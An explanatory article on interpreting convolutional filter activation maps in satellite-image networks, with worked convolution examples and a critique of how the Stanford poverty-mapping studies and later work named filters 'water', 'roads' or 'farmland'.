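# Interpreting Convolutional Filter Activations on Satellite Images: What Activation Maps Reveal About Learned Land-Cover Features

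## Filters, activation maps and land cover

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides many small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the previous layer's output. Researchers use these networks on satellite images to map crops, assess flood damage or estimate how poor a district is. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the network's final predictions. No one chooses what each filter responds to, so researchers have to find out after training.

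One common way to find out what a trained network has learned is to run an image through it and draw a single filter's responses as a picture, called an activation map. Bright cells over a lake in image after image suggest that the network has learned to recognise water. In a 2015 Stanford study, *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, Xie, Jean and colleagues reported filters for roads, buildings and farmland. Such conclusions may well be right, but they combine several claims that need different evidence, and these claims are hard to separate without knowing what a filter computes.

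### What one filter computes

A digital image consists of grids of numbers, one for each colour band. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain how the filter is applied to the image in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. Convolution places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. If the image has several bands, the filter has a separate small grid for each, and all the products go into one sum.

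The layer then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the formula for a single-band image; with a sum over the bands *c* added, and ReLU as the nonlinear function, it reads

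$$A^{(k)}_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b^{(k)} + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=1}^{h}\sum_{v=1}^{w} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\, X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}\Big)$$

Here *X* is the image or the previous layer's output, *F* holds the weights of filter *k*, *b* is its bias, and *h* and *w* are the filter's height and width. The grid *A* is the filter's activation map. Many authors write "feature map" instead, but Dumoulin and Visin use that term for the raw sums, while others use it for what remains after the ReLU. A published figure should be labeled as one or the other, because the raw sums include negative responses that the ReLU sets to zero.

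A five-by-five-pixel patch of shoreline makes a good test in a near-infrared band, where open water is dark and vegetation is bright. In this example, water pixels have the value 1, land pixels have the value 6, and the shoreline has a step in it. The filter *F* has −1 down its left column, +1 down its right column, and a bias of −5.

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&6&6\\1&1&1&6&6\\1&1&1&6&6\\1&1&6&6&6\\1&1&6&6&6\end{bmatrix}\qquad F=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

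The filter covers nine water pixels in the top left corner. Its left column contributes −3 and its right column +3, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the right column lies on land and contributes 18, while the left still contributes −3, so the sum is 15. The nine placements of the filter give the sums *S*. Adding the bias and applying the ReLU turns these into the activation map *A*.

$$S=\begin{bmatrix}0&15&15\\5&15&10\\10&15&5\end{bmatrix}\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&10&10\\0&10&5\\5&10&0\end{bmatrix}$$

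The high values follow the shore, including its step. The filter gives zero over both open water and open land, so "water filter" would be the wrong name for it. Direction also matters, because if the patch is mirrored so that the land lies on the left, no sum rises above zero and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. On a north-up image of a river, this filter would mark the east bank and miss the west bank.

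A filter that responds to the water itself needs different weights, for instance −1 in all nine places with a bias of 20. Over open water the sum is −9, so the response is 11. For the patch above, the map has 11, 6 and 1 down its left column and zero everywhere else. This looks more like a water filter, but it responds only to darkness, so a cloud shadow with the same near-infrared values would also score 11.

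Most networks shrink the maps between convolutions by pooling. A window moves across each map and keeps only the largest value inside it (max pooling) or the average. As *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) notes, pooling works on each filter's map separately, so it does not blend the responses of different filters. However, it loses information about position. Max pooling over the whole shoreline map leaves a single 10, which shows that the patch contains an east bank but not where it is.

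A filter also shrinks the map if its step, or stride, is more than one pixel. For an input *i* pixels wide, a filter *k* wide, a stride of *s*, and *p* zeros added at each edge, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s* + 1, rounded down. For the shoreline patch, the output width is (5 − 3)/1 + 1 = 3. The maps can shrink much further over several layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 maps of 55 by 55 cells after the first layer, and into 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells after the last convolutional layer and its pooling. With pixels ten metres wide, each of those last cells would stand for a block of ground more than 350 metres across.

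An activation map shows where one filter responds, regardless of what the network predicts. A class heat map, such as CAM or Grad-CAM, combines the maps of many filters and weights each by its importance to one predicted class (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024, *Opening the Black-Box*).

### From edges to larger patterns

First-layer filters work directly on pixels, and a window three or seven pixels wide can hold little more than a boundary, a stripe or a blob of colour. According to *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), first layers in a wide range of settings learn Gabor-like filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to an edge at a particular angle. Second-layer filters take the first layer's maps as input, so they can respond to combinations, such as two parallel edges with grey between them, and further layers combine these in turn.

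Zeiler and Fergus trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked filters at random from layers two to five, found each filter's nine strongest responses in a separate set of photographs, and projected each response back to the pixels that caused it. Layer two responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer three to textures such as mesh, layer four to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer five to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards. This progression is a tendency, however, and they used everyday photographs rather than satellite images. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), by contrast, states that in a trained network typically no single filter matches a single concept that a person would recognise, because the evidence is spread over many filters and layers.

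Later filters can respond to larger patterns because their receptive fields are larger. The receptive field is the patch of the input image that can influence one cell of an activation map. For one 3×3 layer it is three pixels wide; a second such layer makes it five, and a third seven. Pooling speeds up the growth, since one step on a shrunken map spans several pixels of the original. For a plain stack of *L* layers with filter (or pooling window) widths *k* and strides *s*, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width

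$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In a network with three 3×3 convolutions at stride one, and 2×2 pooling at stride two after each of the first two, each unit in the third convolutional layer has a receptive field 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 18 pixels wide.

Most pixels in a unit's theoretical receptive field have very little influence on its response, because pixels near the edge reach the output along far fewer paths through the network than pixels at the centre. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to that number.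 Training can enlarge the effective region, but the theoretical receptive field remains an upper limit on how much ground a response can depend on, and the actual area is often much smaller.

### What changes when the camera is in orbit

Each pixel from a satellite sensor covers a fixed area of ground, whereas the size of a tree in a photograph depends on where the photographer stood. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024), which argues that satellite data need their own machine-learning methods, lists pixel widths of 0.3 metres for the WorldView-3 satellite and 500 metres for the MODIS sensor. The 18-pixel receptive field above therefore covers about 5 metres of ground in a WorldView-3 image, enough for a car. It covers 180 metres at ten metres per pixel, perhaps a field or two, and nine kilometres in MODIS data. Two studies of the same layer in the same network can therefore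 be examining quite different things if their images differ in resolution.

Satellite images also have no natural "up". Roads and shores run in every direction, and a convolutional network has no built-in way to treat a rotated pattern as the same pattern, as the east-bank filter shows. Rolf and colleagues cite work on land-cover mapping in which a small network designed to handle rotation outperformed a larger ordinary one. Someone reading activation maps may therefore find one kind of land cover divided among several filters, each covering some of the angles.

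Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, records 13 spectral bands across visible, near-infrared and shortwave infrared light, while an ordinary camera records only red, green and blue. Rolf and colleagues note that common software libraries supply pretrained models only for three-band images, and that researchers who start from such a model often drop the other bands. When they do, the network's filters cannot respond to near-infrared light.

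Remote-sensing specialists were combining bands into simple formulas, spectral indices, long before they had neural networks. The best known is the normalized difference vegetation index, which USGS's *Landsat Normalized Difference Vegetation Index* defines from the red (R) and near-infrared (NIR) values of a pixel:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR}-\text{R}}{\text{NIR}+\text{R}}$$

It works, as NASA explains, because healthy vegetation absorbs most of the visible light that reaches it and reflects much of the near-infrared. A pixel that reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red has an NDVI of 0.8; bare soil at 30% and 20% has 0.2. The corresponding index for open water, NDWI, uses the green band (G):

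$$\text{NDWI} = \frac{\text{G}-\text{NIR}}{\text{G}+\text{NIR}}$$

Water that reflects 6% of green light and 2% of near-infrared has an NDWI of 0.5, while leafy ground scores well below zero. Some authors use the name NDWI for a different index, which measures moisture in leaves, so it helps to check which bands were used. Both indices lie between −1 and +1, and the division makes them fairly insensitive to overall brightness, so halving both bands leaves the result unchanged. Neither index uses information about shape, texture or neighbouring pixels.

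Maps often already exist of the ground shown in a satellite image, and the image's coordinates make it possible to match the two. With ordinary photographs, a person has to outline the objects in each picture before anyone can check a filter against them. *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization* (Rao and Rolf, 2025) lists land-cover maps, elevation models and human annotations among the layers available for the same places. With such a reference map, researchers can score a filter over thousands of images. However, Rao and Rolf refer to *predicted* land-cover maps, since many are themselves model outputs and can contain errors. A map made in one year or season may also not match an image from another.

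### Land cover and land use

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) defines land cover as "the observed (bio)physical cover on the earth's surface". It adds that, strictly, this means only vegetation and man-made features, since bare rock and bare soil are the land itself, and that whether water qualifies is disputed. In practice, scientists count all of these as land cover. Land use refers to the arrangements, activities and inputs by which people produce, change or maintain a type of land cover.

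People often confuse land use with land cover. Extension's *What is the difference between land use and land cover?* lists reservoirs, shopping centres and state parks as uses, and water, grassland and deciduous forest as covers. Places with different uses can have the same cover, such as a reservoir and a natural lake, a pasture and an airfield's grass strip, or a road and a car park with the same asphalt. A filter responds to pixel values, which record cover, so it can detect use only where that use leaves a visible trace, such as the straight edges of a ploughed field. Naming a filter "farmland" is therefore a stronger claim than naming it "grass". FAO found that existing classification schemes often define their classes imprecisely or let them overlap, so a filter may score badly against "forest" on one reference map and well on another.

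### Three claims behind one name

Suppose a figure shows a filter with high responses over a lake, and the caption labels it a water filter. The label implies at least that the filter responds where there is water. A reference map can be used to test this over many images, not just the few in the figure. High responses should fall on water and low ones elsewhere. The darkness filter from the shoreline example might pass this test on flat, cloudless farmland but fail in mountains, where slopes cast shadows.

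A stronger reading is that the filter represents water itself rather than something that occurs with it. Water is dark in the near-infrared, usually smooth, and often lined with trees, and a filter that responded to any one of these features would agree with a water map much of the time. A first-layer filter with a weight of +1 on green and −1 on near-infrared computes the numerator of NDWI without using shape. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar case in photographs. The nine patches that activated one layer-five filter most strongly seemed to have little in common. Only the projections back to pixels showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

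A filter's strong response doesn't show that the network uses the filter for its prediction, though most readers will also take the caption to mean that it does. Zeiler and Fergus have evidence of this from sliding a grey square across test photographs. At each position, they recorded the total response of the layer-five filter that had been strongest on the uncovered photograph, and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the strongest filter responded to people's faces, while the prediction depended on the dog. Likewise, in a network that estimates poverty, a filter that traces every river in Uganda could have almost no effect on the estimate, and a filter with no obvious name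 might have a large one. Testing whether a filter matters requires altering it and measuring whether the prediction changes.

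## How filters came to be named "water" or "roads"

The practice of naming filters in satellite networks owes much to a Stanford University group that wanted to map poverty in Africa. The group's main goal was to predict poverty from images of places where hardly anyone had measured incomes, but the researchers also looked at their network's filters to see what it had learned. They first described the method in the 2015 study by Xie and colleagues, and then in a 2016 article in *Science* that used survey data from more countries. Later researchers made similar claims about their own networks, often in nearly the same words.

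### Night lights in place of poverty data

Xie and colleagues had poverty data for only 643 places in Uganda, each a group of households from a national survey in 2011 and 2012. That is far too few examples to train a convolutional network, which has millions of weights. They therefore used transfer learning, which trains a network on a task with plenty of data and then applies what it learned to a task with little. They trained their network on two data-rich tasks before turning to poverty.

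The first was recognising objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Other researchers had already trained a network called VGG-F on it, and Xie and colleagues started from that network's weights. The network's early filters respond to edges and corners, which also occur in satellite images. However, ImageNet photographs centre on an object, whereas a satellite image shows the ground from above, often with no central object.

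The network's second task was to estimate how bright a place is at night from a daytime satellite image of it. Night-time brightness is a rough sign of economic activity. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration publishes it for the whole world in cells about a kilometre wide, so no one has to label images by hand. Xie and colleagues downloaded more than 330,000 daytime images from Google's mapping service, all near survey sites in Africa. Each image was 400 pixels wide and covered about a kilometre, so each pixel was roughly 2.5 metres wide, fine enough to show roads and large buildings.

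About 58% of these images had a brightness of zero, so a network could have scored well by labeling nearly every image dark. Xie and colleagues therefore dropped many of the dark images, repeated some of the bright ones, and grouped the brightness levels into three balanced classes. They trained the network on 150,000 images and validated it on 8,000 others.

VGG-F takes images 224 pixels wide, and cropping the satellite images to that size discarded more than 68% of each one. Xie and colleagues rebuilt the last layers so that the network could slide across the whole image. It then computed 4,096 numbers for each of four overlapping quadrants and averaged the four sets. This version chose the right brightness class for 71.7% of the validation images, compared with 70.0% for the cropped version and about a third for guessing.

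For the poverty model, Xie and colleagues removed the part of the network that chose a brightness class and kept the 4,096 numbers. The published survey locations had been deliberately shifted by up to five kilometres to protect the households' privacy, so the researchers averaged the numbers for each of the 643 places over about 100 images covering a ten-kilometre square. Logistic regression, which weights each number and converts the total into a probability, then predicted whether most households there were below the poverty line. No one marked roads, lakes or fields for the network at any stage.

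### From the top 25 images to a name

The filters that Xie and colleagues named are in the fifth convolutional layer. For each filter, they worked as follows:

1. They ran an image through the network as far as the fifth layer and took the filter's responses.
2. They applied the ReLU.
3. They averaged the resulting activation map into a single number, the filter's activation level for that image.
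4. They repeated this for the other images and ranked the images by activation level.
5. They inspected the 25 highest-ranked images and named the filter after what these had in common.
6. They drew the filter's activation maps for the same images and checked that the bright areas fell on the thing they had named.

In this way, Xie and colleagues found that "many filters" had learned to identify urban areas, water, roads, barren land, forests and farmland. Their figures show four filters, with five images for each in the main figure and all 25 for each in an appendix. The fifth layer of a standard VGG-F network has 256 filters, so the figures cover fewer than 2% of them. The researchers did not report how they chose the four, or how many of the others had an obvious name.

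Averaging the map in the third step favors images whose patterns fill the frame. Suppose a filter's map has 100 cells. A narrow river that produces a response of 10 in five cells and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.5. A forest that produces a response of 1 in every cell has an average of 1, so it ranks above the river even though the filter responds ten times as strongly to the river. Someone who looked only at the top images might then label the filter "forest". Ranking by the single strongest response, as Zeiler and Fergus did with everyday photographs, would put the river first.

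Three of the four filters have fairly simple names: urban areas, roads, and farmland with grid-like patterns. The fourth responds to several kinds of land cover. The main-text caption lists water, plains and forests, while the appendix caption for what appears to be the same filter lists water, barren land and forest. Neither figure shows a filter for water alone.

Xie and colleagues attribute the mixture to the training task. Lakes, forests and empty land are all dark at night, and the network only had to distinguish levels of brightness, so it did not need to separate them. If so, "unlit land" would be a better name for the filter than any kind of land cover. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The three kinds of ground can also look alike from above, as large, dark, fairly even surfaces, and the original VGG-F filter may have grouped them before it was trained on night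 lights. Comparing the filter before and after that training would help to decide between these explanations.

### Naming and checking on the same images

Xie and colleagues wrote that the activation maps "confirm our interpretation". The maps do add evidence, because they show where in a picture the filter responds. A high rank shows only that something in the picture activates the filter, and the twenty-five pictures of towns contain roofs, trees and bare yards as well as roads. If the bright cells had fallen on roofs, the name "roads" would have been wrong. In the published examples, the road filter's strongest responses coincide with stretches of road.

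Beyond that, the check is weak because the researchers tested the name on the same images they had used to choose it. Each image was in the set because the filter responded strongly to it, so every map was bound to have bright areas. An image full of roads that the filter did not respond to could not have entered the top 25, so the procedure doesn't show how many roads the filter misses.

It can also hide other things that set off the filter, simply because they are rare in the collection. Imagine a filter that responds equally strongly to any long, pale line. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,000 validation images contain a prominent road and 50 contain a dry riverbed that looks much the same to the filter. If chance decides which of these 2,050 images make the top 25, the probability that all 25 show roads is

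$$\frac{2000}{2050}\cdot\frac{1999}{2049}\cdots\frac{1976}{2026}\approx 0.54$$

More often than not, the researchers would see 25 roads, name the filter "road", and find every activation map consistent with that name. In a drier region with more riverbeds than roads, they might give the same filter a different name.

The Stanford images were also a biased sample of African land, because they came from areas around household surveys, where people live. Balancing the brightness classes further increased the share of well-lit places. As a result, roads and buildings are more common among the candidates for the top 25 than they would be in images taken at random from the continent.

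A fairer check would test the name on new images, chosen without regard to the filter's response, and count both the roads the filter misses and the other things it marks. Xie and colleagues had little reason to do this, since they were using the pictures to support an argument about transfer learning. Problems arise when readers treat the pictures as a measurement of what the filters detect.

### What the poverty predictions add

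Xie and colleagues also compared their 4,096 numbers, the "transfer" features, with several alternatives on the 643 places in Uganda. The "survey" features, which were the standard to aim for, are household survey answers about things a satellite might in principle detect, such as roof material and distance to infrastructure. AUROC, which the paper calls AUC, is here the chance that a randomly chosen poor place gets a higher poverty score than a randomly chosen place that is not poor; guessing would give 0.5.

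| Features used to predict poverty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Transfer (ImageNet, then night lights) | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| ImageNet network and night lights combined | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet network only | 0.686 | 0.690 |
| Night lights only | 0.526 | 0.719 |

AUROC is a better guide than accuracy here. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that only about 21% of the places counted as poor, so a model that called every place "not poor" would have been right about 79% of the time, more often than any model in the table. That model would be useless for finding poor places, and its AUROC would be 0.5. By AUROC, the transfer features come close to the survey answers and clearly beat the ImageNet features. Still, a network trained only on everyday photographs reached 0.690, so the night lights improved features that already contained some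 information about poverty.

The transfer features also contain more than an estimate of brightness. Among places with no measurable light at night, 51% were below the poverty line. The model that used only night lights classified almost all of these places as poor, while the transfer model classified 52% as poor. That is close to the true share, but it does not show that the model identified the right places.

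As a further check, Xie and colleagues tried two older ways of summarising an image. A colour histogram counts how many pixels have each colour, and a histogram of oriented gradients counts edges by direction. Models built on these did only slightly better than guessing, so the researchers concluded that their features contain "information more complex than just edges and colors".

This is good evidence about the 4,096 numbers taken together, but much weaker evidence about any single named filter. Those numbers come from the end of the network, after later layers have recombined the fifth layer's maps, and the poverty model could have used any mixture of them. A filter named "water" might respond only to dark blue pixels even if the network as a whole uses shape and texture well. Xie and colleagues also did not measure how much the four filters in their figures contributed to the poverty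 predictions. They called the named features "extremely useful socioeconomic indicators", which is a reasonable guess about roads and towns, but the comparison did not test it.

### A firmer claim in *Science*

*Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, a 2016 article by Jean, Burke and colleagues, extended the method to Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda. It kept the sequence of ImageNet, night lights and survey data, but replaced the yes-or-no poverty label with household spending and an index of household assets. The last step was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights to keep a model with thousands of inputs from memorising a few hundred survey results. On places left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 37 to 55% of the variation in spending across four of the countries, and 55 to 75% of that in assets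 across all five.

The wording about the filters became more confident over time. In the 2015 appendix, Xie and colleagues wrote that each filter "seems to activate" for a type of ground. Jean and colleagues later wrote that the model is "clearly able to discern semantically meaningful features", and listed urban areas, roads, bodies of water and agricultural areas. They added that the network "learns on its own that these features are useful" for estimating night-time brightness. That last claim is about which features the network uses, and activation maps cannot establish this.

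The article's figure again shows four filters, but with only one satellite image for each. Each image appears beside the filter's activation map and again with the map overlaid in pink. The labels are urban areas, nonurban areas, water and roads. "Nonurban" covers fields, forest and desert, so no filter is labelled as agricultural. Unlike the earlier figures, this one has a filter labelled simply "water", but one image cannot show whether that filter also responds to forest or bare ground, as the mixed filter in the first study did.

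Jean and colleagues tested their predictions much more thoroughly than their filter names. To see whether the results could have arisen by chance, they randomly assigned the satellite images to the wrong survey locations, retrained the model, and repeated this 1,000 times for each country. The model with the correct images did far better than any shuffled one. The article's main text has no comparable test for the filters. It gives no score for how well the water filter matches water, no control, and no count of the filters the researchers could or could not name.

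Burke and Jean (2016) released the data and code for *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* as *Poverty mapping replication code*. According to the notes for the code, users can generate all the figures in the main text except the one with the filters, because the team built that one from specific satellite images. Readers therefore cannot run the code to find out how typical those four images are.

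Outside the journal, the claim lost most of its remaining qualifications. In Stanford's announcement of the article, Jean said that the algorithm had learned to pick out "many things that are easily recognizable to humans", such as roads, urban areas and farmland. An article from Brookings, a policy institute in Washington, went further, reporting that in both work on African data and a study of Sri Lanka, information such as building density, roads, type of farmland and bodies of water was "most important for predicting poverty". The Sri Lanka researchers had chosen in advance which features to measure, so they could at least compare those features' weights. Ranking roads against water in a network like Stanford's would require testing how its predictions depend on each, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Jean and colleagues described such a test in their main text.

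### How the practice spread

Four years later, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), including several members of the Stanford group, published *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*. They predicted the wealth of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries from Landsat images, whose pixels are 30 metres wide. Their model explained about 70% of the variation in wealth in countries it had not seen in training. They also reported semantically meaningful filters for urban areas, agricultural regions, water bodies and deserts, and included the pictures in a supplement. Roads are not on the list, perhaps because most rural roads are much narrower than a Landsat pixel.

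Yeh and colleagues used night lights as an extra input instead of a training task, and trained the whole network directly on wealth. This worked better than the older method, even with fewer than 1,000 villages to learn from. They also found that a far simpler model, which predicted a place's wealth from places with similar night lights, did nearly as well as the neural networks at telling richer places from poorer ones. That model used no daytime images, so it had no filters for water or farmland. Good predictions of where wealth lies are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise land cover. Daytime images mattered more for predicting changes over time. Networks that used them explained about 15% of the variation in how village wealth had changed, while networks with night lights alone explained less than 1%.

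More recent wealth mapping also uses night lights as an input, with newer satellites and larger networks. In *High-resolution wealth maps reveal Africa's nonlinear trajectory of development and inequality*, for example, a ResNet-50 extracts features from Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images, a decoder restores spatial detail, and the model then merges in features from the night lights.

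Filter names also moved from one task to another. *Accurate intercensal estimates of energy access to track Sustainable Development Goal 7* (2022) estimates how many households in each district of Senegal have electricity and clean cooking fuel. Its researchers reused a ResNet-18 that earlier work had used to predict asset wealth. They ran Landsat images through it and collected 512 numbers for each tile of ground. In a standard ResNet-18, each of these numbers is the average of one filter's activation map, the same quantity Xie and colleagues used to rank their images.

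The figure in *Accurate intercensal estimates of energy access to track Sustainable Development Goal 7* closely follows the Stanford pattern. It shows top-activating images and activation maps for four selected features, which "appear to correspond" to dense urban areas, sparse rural areas, agricultural land and water bodies. These names explain little about the estimates themselves, because the researchers compressed the 512 numbers into 20 principal components, each a weighted blend of all 512, before fitting their model. Even a perfectly named water filter would have contributed to the electricity estimates only as part of these blends, together with separate data on night lights and airborne particles. Using all these inputs together, the model explained 77% of the regional variation in electricity access in 2020 and 86% for clean fuel.

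The term "activation map" also spread, but its meaning varied. Oughton and Mathur (2020), in *Predicting cell phone adoption metrics using machine learning and satellite imagery*, used a network pretrained on ImageNet to estimate phone ownership and spending in Malawi and Ethiopia. Their activation maps come from guided backpropagation, which starts from an image's known class and works back through the network to find the pixels whose brightening would most raise that class's score. Like a class heat map, each map is tied to one class and draws on many filters, so it cannot show what any single filter responds to.

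Oughton and Mathur showed three images. In two of them, the maps highlighted roads, as one would hope. In one of these, the network also responded to a lake, which they called a strange result. This may not have been an error, since living beside a lake could well correlate with owning a phone, but the map is not enough to tell. The third was a night-time image that the supplier had included by accident, and the network responded even more widely to it, in irrelevant places. Oughton and Mathur warned that the network could behave unpredictably in use. They also noted that someone has to judge each map by eye, which made it hard to draw conclusions about their full set of more than 20,000 images.

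## Choosing the layer, the display and the images

Oughton and Mathur had to judge each of their maps by eye, and how a map looks depends partly on the researcher's choices. The researcher picks a layer, takes its values from before or after the ReLU, sets a brightness scale, enlarges the grid to fit the photograph, perhaps hides the weaker responses, and decides which filters and images to print. A poor choice can make a vague filter look precise or a nearly inactive one look active, but most poor choices leave signs that a reader can spot.

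### The layer and the ground under one cell

Later layers can respond to larger patterns but have coarser maps. *Wetland Feature Maps* (2026), which displays maps from inside a wetland-mapping network, reports that the number of filters increases from 64 at the first level to 128 at the second, while the maps shrink from 256 cells wide to 128.

A layer can be too early to support a land-cover name. In *Enhancement of land-use change modeling using convolutional neural networks*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2018) trained two networks on satellite images of Saitama, a prefecture next to Tokyo. One predicted changes in land use directly, and the other first learned to remove added noise from images. The researchers showed first-layer maps from both and noted that high values in the second network's maps resembled "the skeleton of geographical objects". The first-layer filters are three pixels wide,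 or 45 metres at 15 metres per pixel. A filter that small can trace the edge of a field, a road or a reservoir without distinguishing between them. If an activation map looks like a pencil sketch of the photograph, the layer is probably too early.

However, going deeper doesn't reliably make filters easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could predict the responses of filters in nine networks, and layer depth made little difference in most of them. Size is a better guide to choosing a layer. The receptive field should be large enough to hold the object, and a cell of the activation map should not be much wider than the object.

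For the Stanford network, anyone can work out both sizes. It began as VGG-F, which Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Return of the Devil in the Details* under the name CNN-F. Their table gives the width and stride of every filter, but for pooling it gives only the factor by which the map shrinks. The layer file that ksimonyan posted as *CNN_F model from the BMVC-2014 paper* lists pooling windows three cells wide that move two cells at a time. For the fifth convolutional layer, the receptive-field formula then gives

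$$r = 1 + 10 + 2\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 8 + 2\cdot 8 + 3\,(2\cdot 16) = 163 \text{ pixels}$$

Windows two cells wide would have given an answer of 151. Xie and colleagues downloaded their images at zoom level 16, where a pixel spans 2.389 metres at the equator, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Zoom levels*.

| Convolutional layer | Step between cells (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) | Step on the ground | Receptive field on the ground |
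|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 10 m | 26 m |
| 2 | 8 | 51 | 19 m | 122 m |
| 3 | 16 | 99 | 38 m | 237 m |
| 4 | 16 | 131 | 38 m | 313 m |
| 5 | 16 | 163 | 38 m | 389 m |

Away from the equator, the ground distances shrink with the cosine of the latitude, so they are 13% smaller at 30 degrees. A 400-pixel image produces a fifth-layer map of 24 by 24 cells.

A road eight metres wide is a little over three pixels across. Where it runs straight through a fifth-layer cell, it fills about a fifth of the cell's area but only about 2% of the receptive field. A line of bright cells along the road therefore shows that the filter responds to something that follows the road's course, which could be the road surface or the houses, ditches or cleared verges beside it. The effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one, but even the middle third of the theoretical field is 130 metres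 wide. Xie and colleagues could reasonably say that the filter's strongest responses coincide with roads. To show that it detects the road itself, they would need finer images, or a test that paints out the road, leaves its surroundings alone and checks whether the response disappears.

### Before or after the ReLU

The next layer receives only the values after the ReLU, so these are the right ones for a figure about what the rest of the network can use. The values before the ReLU show more about how the filter responds where its final output is zero. When the east-bank filter from the earlier example is applied to the mirrored shoreline, these values are −5 over open water and as low as −20 along the bank, but the ReLU sets them all to zero.

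Using activations from before or after the ReLU also affects which images rank highest. Suppose a road gives a response of 10 in 24 of the 576 cells, and the surrounding fields give −1 in the rest. The average is 0.42 after the ReLU and −0.54 before it. Ranked by the average before the ReLU, an image with a response of 0.1 in every cell would place above the image of the road.

Values from before the ReLU help find the images that activate a filter least, since many images may tie at zero after it. Maps of these values need a colour bar with zero clearly marked, because a plotting program may stretch the mirrored shoreline's range of −20 to −5 from black to white. The open water would then look bright, even though the ReLU sets all of these values to zero.

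### Brightness, enlargement and cut-offs

Many figures scale each map to its own maximum. Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, stretches every grid between its own lowest and highest values unless the user sets the limits. If a filter peaks at 40 over a town and at 0.4 over a forest, the two maps will look equally bright at their peaks, although the forest peak is a hundred times weaker. A fully bright patch in every map on a page, including maps of places without the feature the filter is said to detect, suggests that each map was scaled separately.

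Using one brightness scale for all the images of a given filter keeps very weak responses dark. White could represent the 99.9th percentile of the filter's values across the whole collection. Different filters may still need different scales, because the sizes of their responses aren't directly comparable. For example, multiplying a fifth-layer filter's weights and bias by ten, and dividing the next layer's weights on its output by ten, leaves every prediction unchanged. A small plot of each filter's values helps readers interpret its scale. *In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) shows one network's activation images next to the distributions of their values.

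Enlarging an activation map adds detail that the network never computed. Stretching a 24-by-24 map over a 400-by-400-pixel photograph spreads 576 numbers over 160,000 pixels, about 278 pixels for each number. Smoothing then blurs the edges between cells, and a chain of five or six cells can become a band that seems to follow every bend of a river. Printing the map without smoothing makes its real resolution obvious.

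Simple stretching also moves the responses. Based on the published layer sizes, the first column of fifth-layer cells should be centred about 17 pixels from the left edge of the image, but stretching centres it about 8 pixels from the edge. The error is 9 pixels, or 22 metres, nearly three times the width of the eight-metre road. It shrinks towards the middle of the image and grows again, in the opposite direction, towards the right edge. Near the border, the cells' receptive fields also extend past the image, and the network fills the gap with zeros. This affects about 60% of the cells in a 24-by-24 map to some degree, so a bright or dark rim may be caused by the zeros rather than by anything on the ground.

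Some figures hide all responses below a cut-off, which can make a filter look more selective than it is. Suppose a filter responds at 10 to roads and at 6 to bare yards. With a cut-off of 7, the figure shows only the roads, but with a cut-off of 5 it shows the yards too. A cut-off that keeps the top 5% of each map always leaves about 29 bright cells, even where the filter hardly responds. It is safer to set one cut-off from the filter's responses over the whole collection and to print the full map beside the trimmed one. Scoring a filter against a land-cover map by IoU also requires a cut-off, and the choice changes the score.

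### What the top images leave out

Ranking images by the average of the map, as Xie and colleagues did, favours features that cover the most ground. The road from the ReLU example, with its average of 0.42, would rank below forest with a response of only 0.5 in every cell, and would need a response above 12 to overtake it. Ranking by the strongest cell puts the road first, but it also lets a single bright metal roof put an image at the top. Where the two rankings give different sets of images, a careful researcher would show both in the figure.

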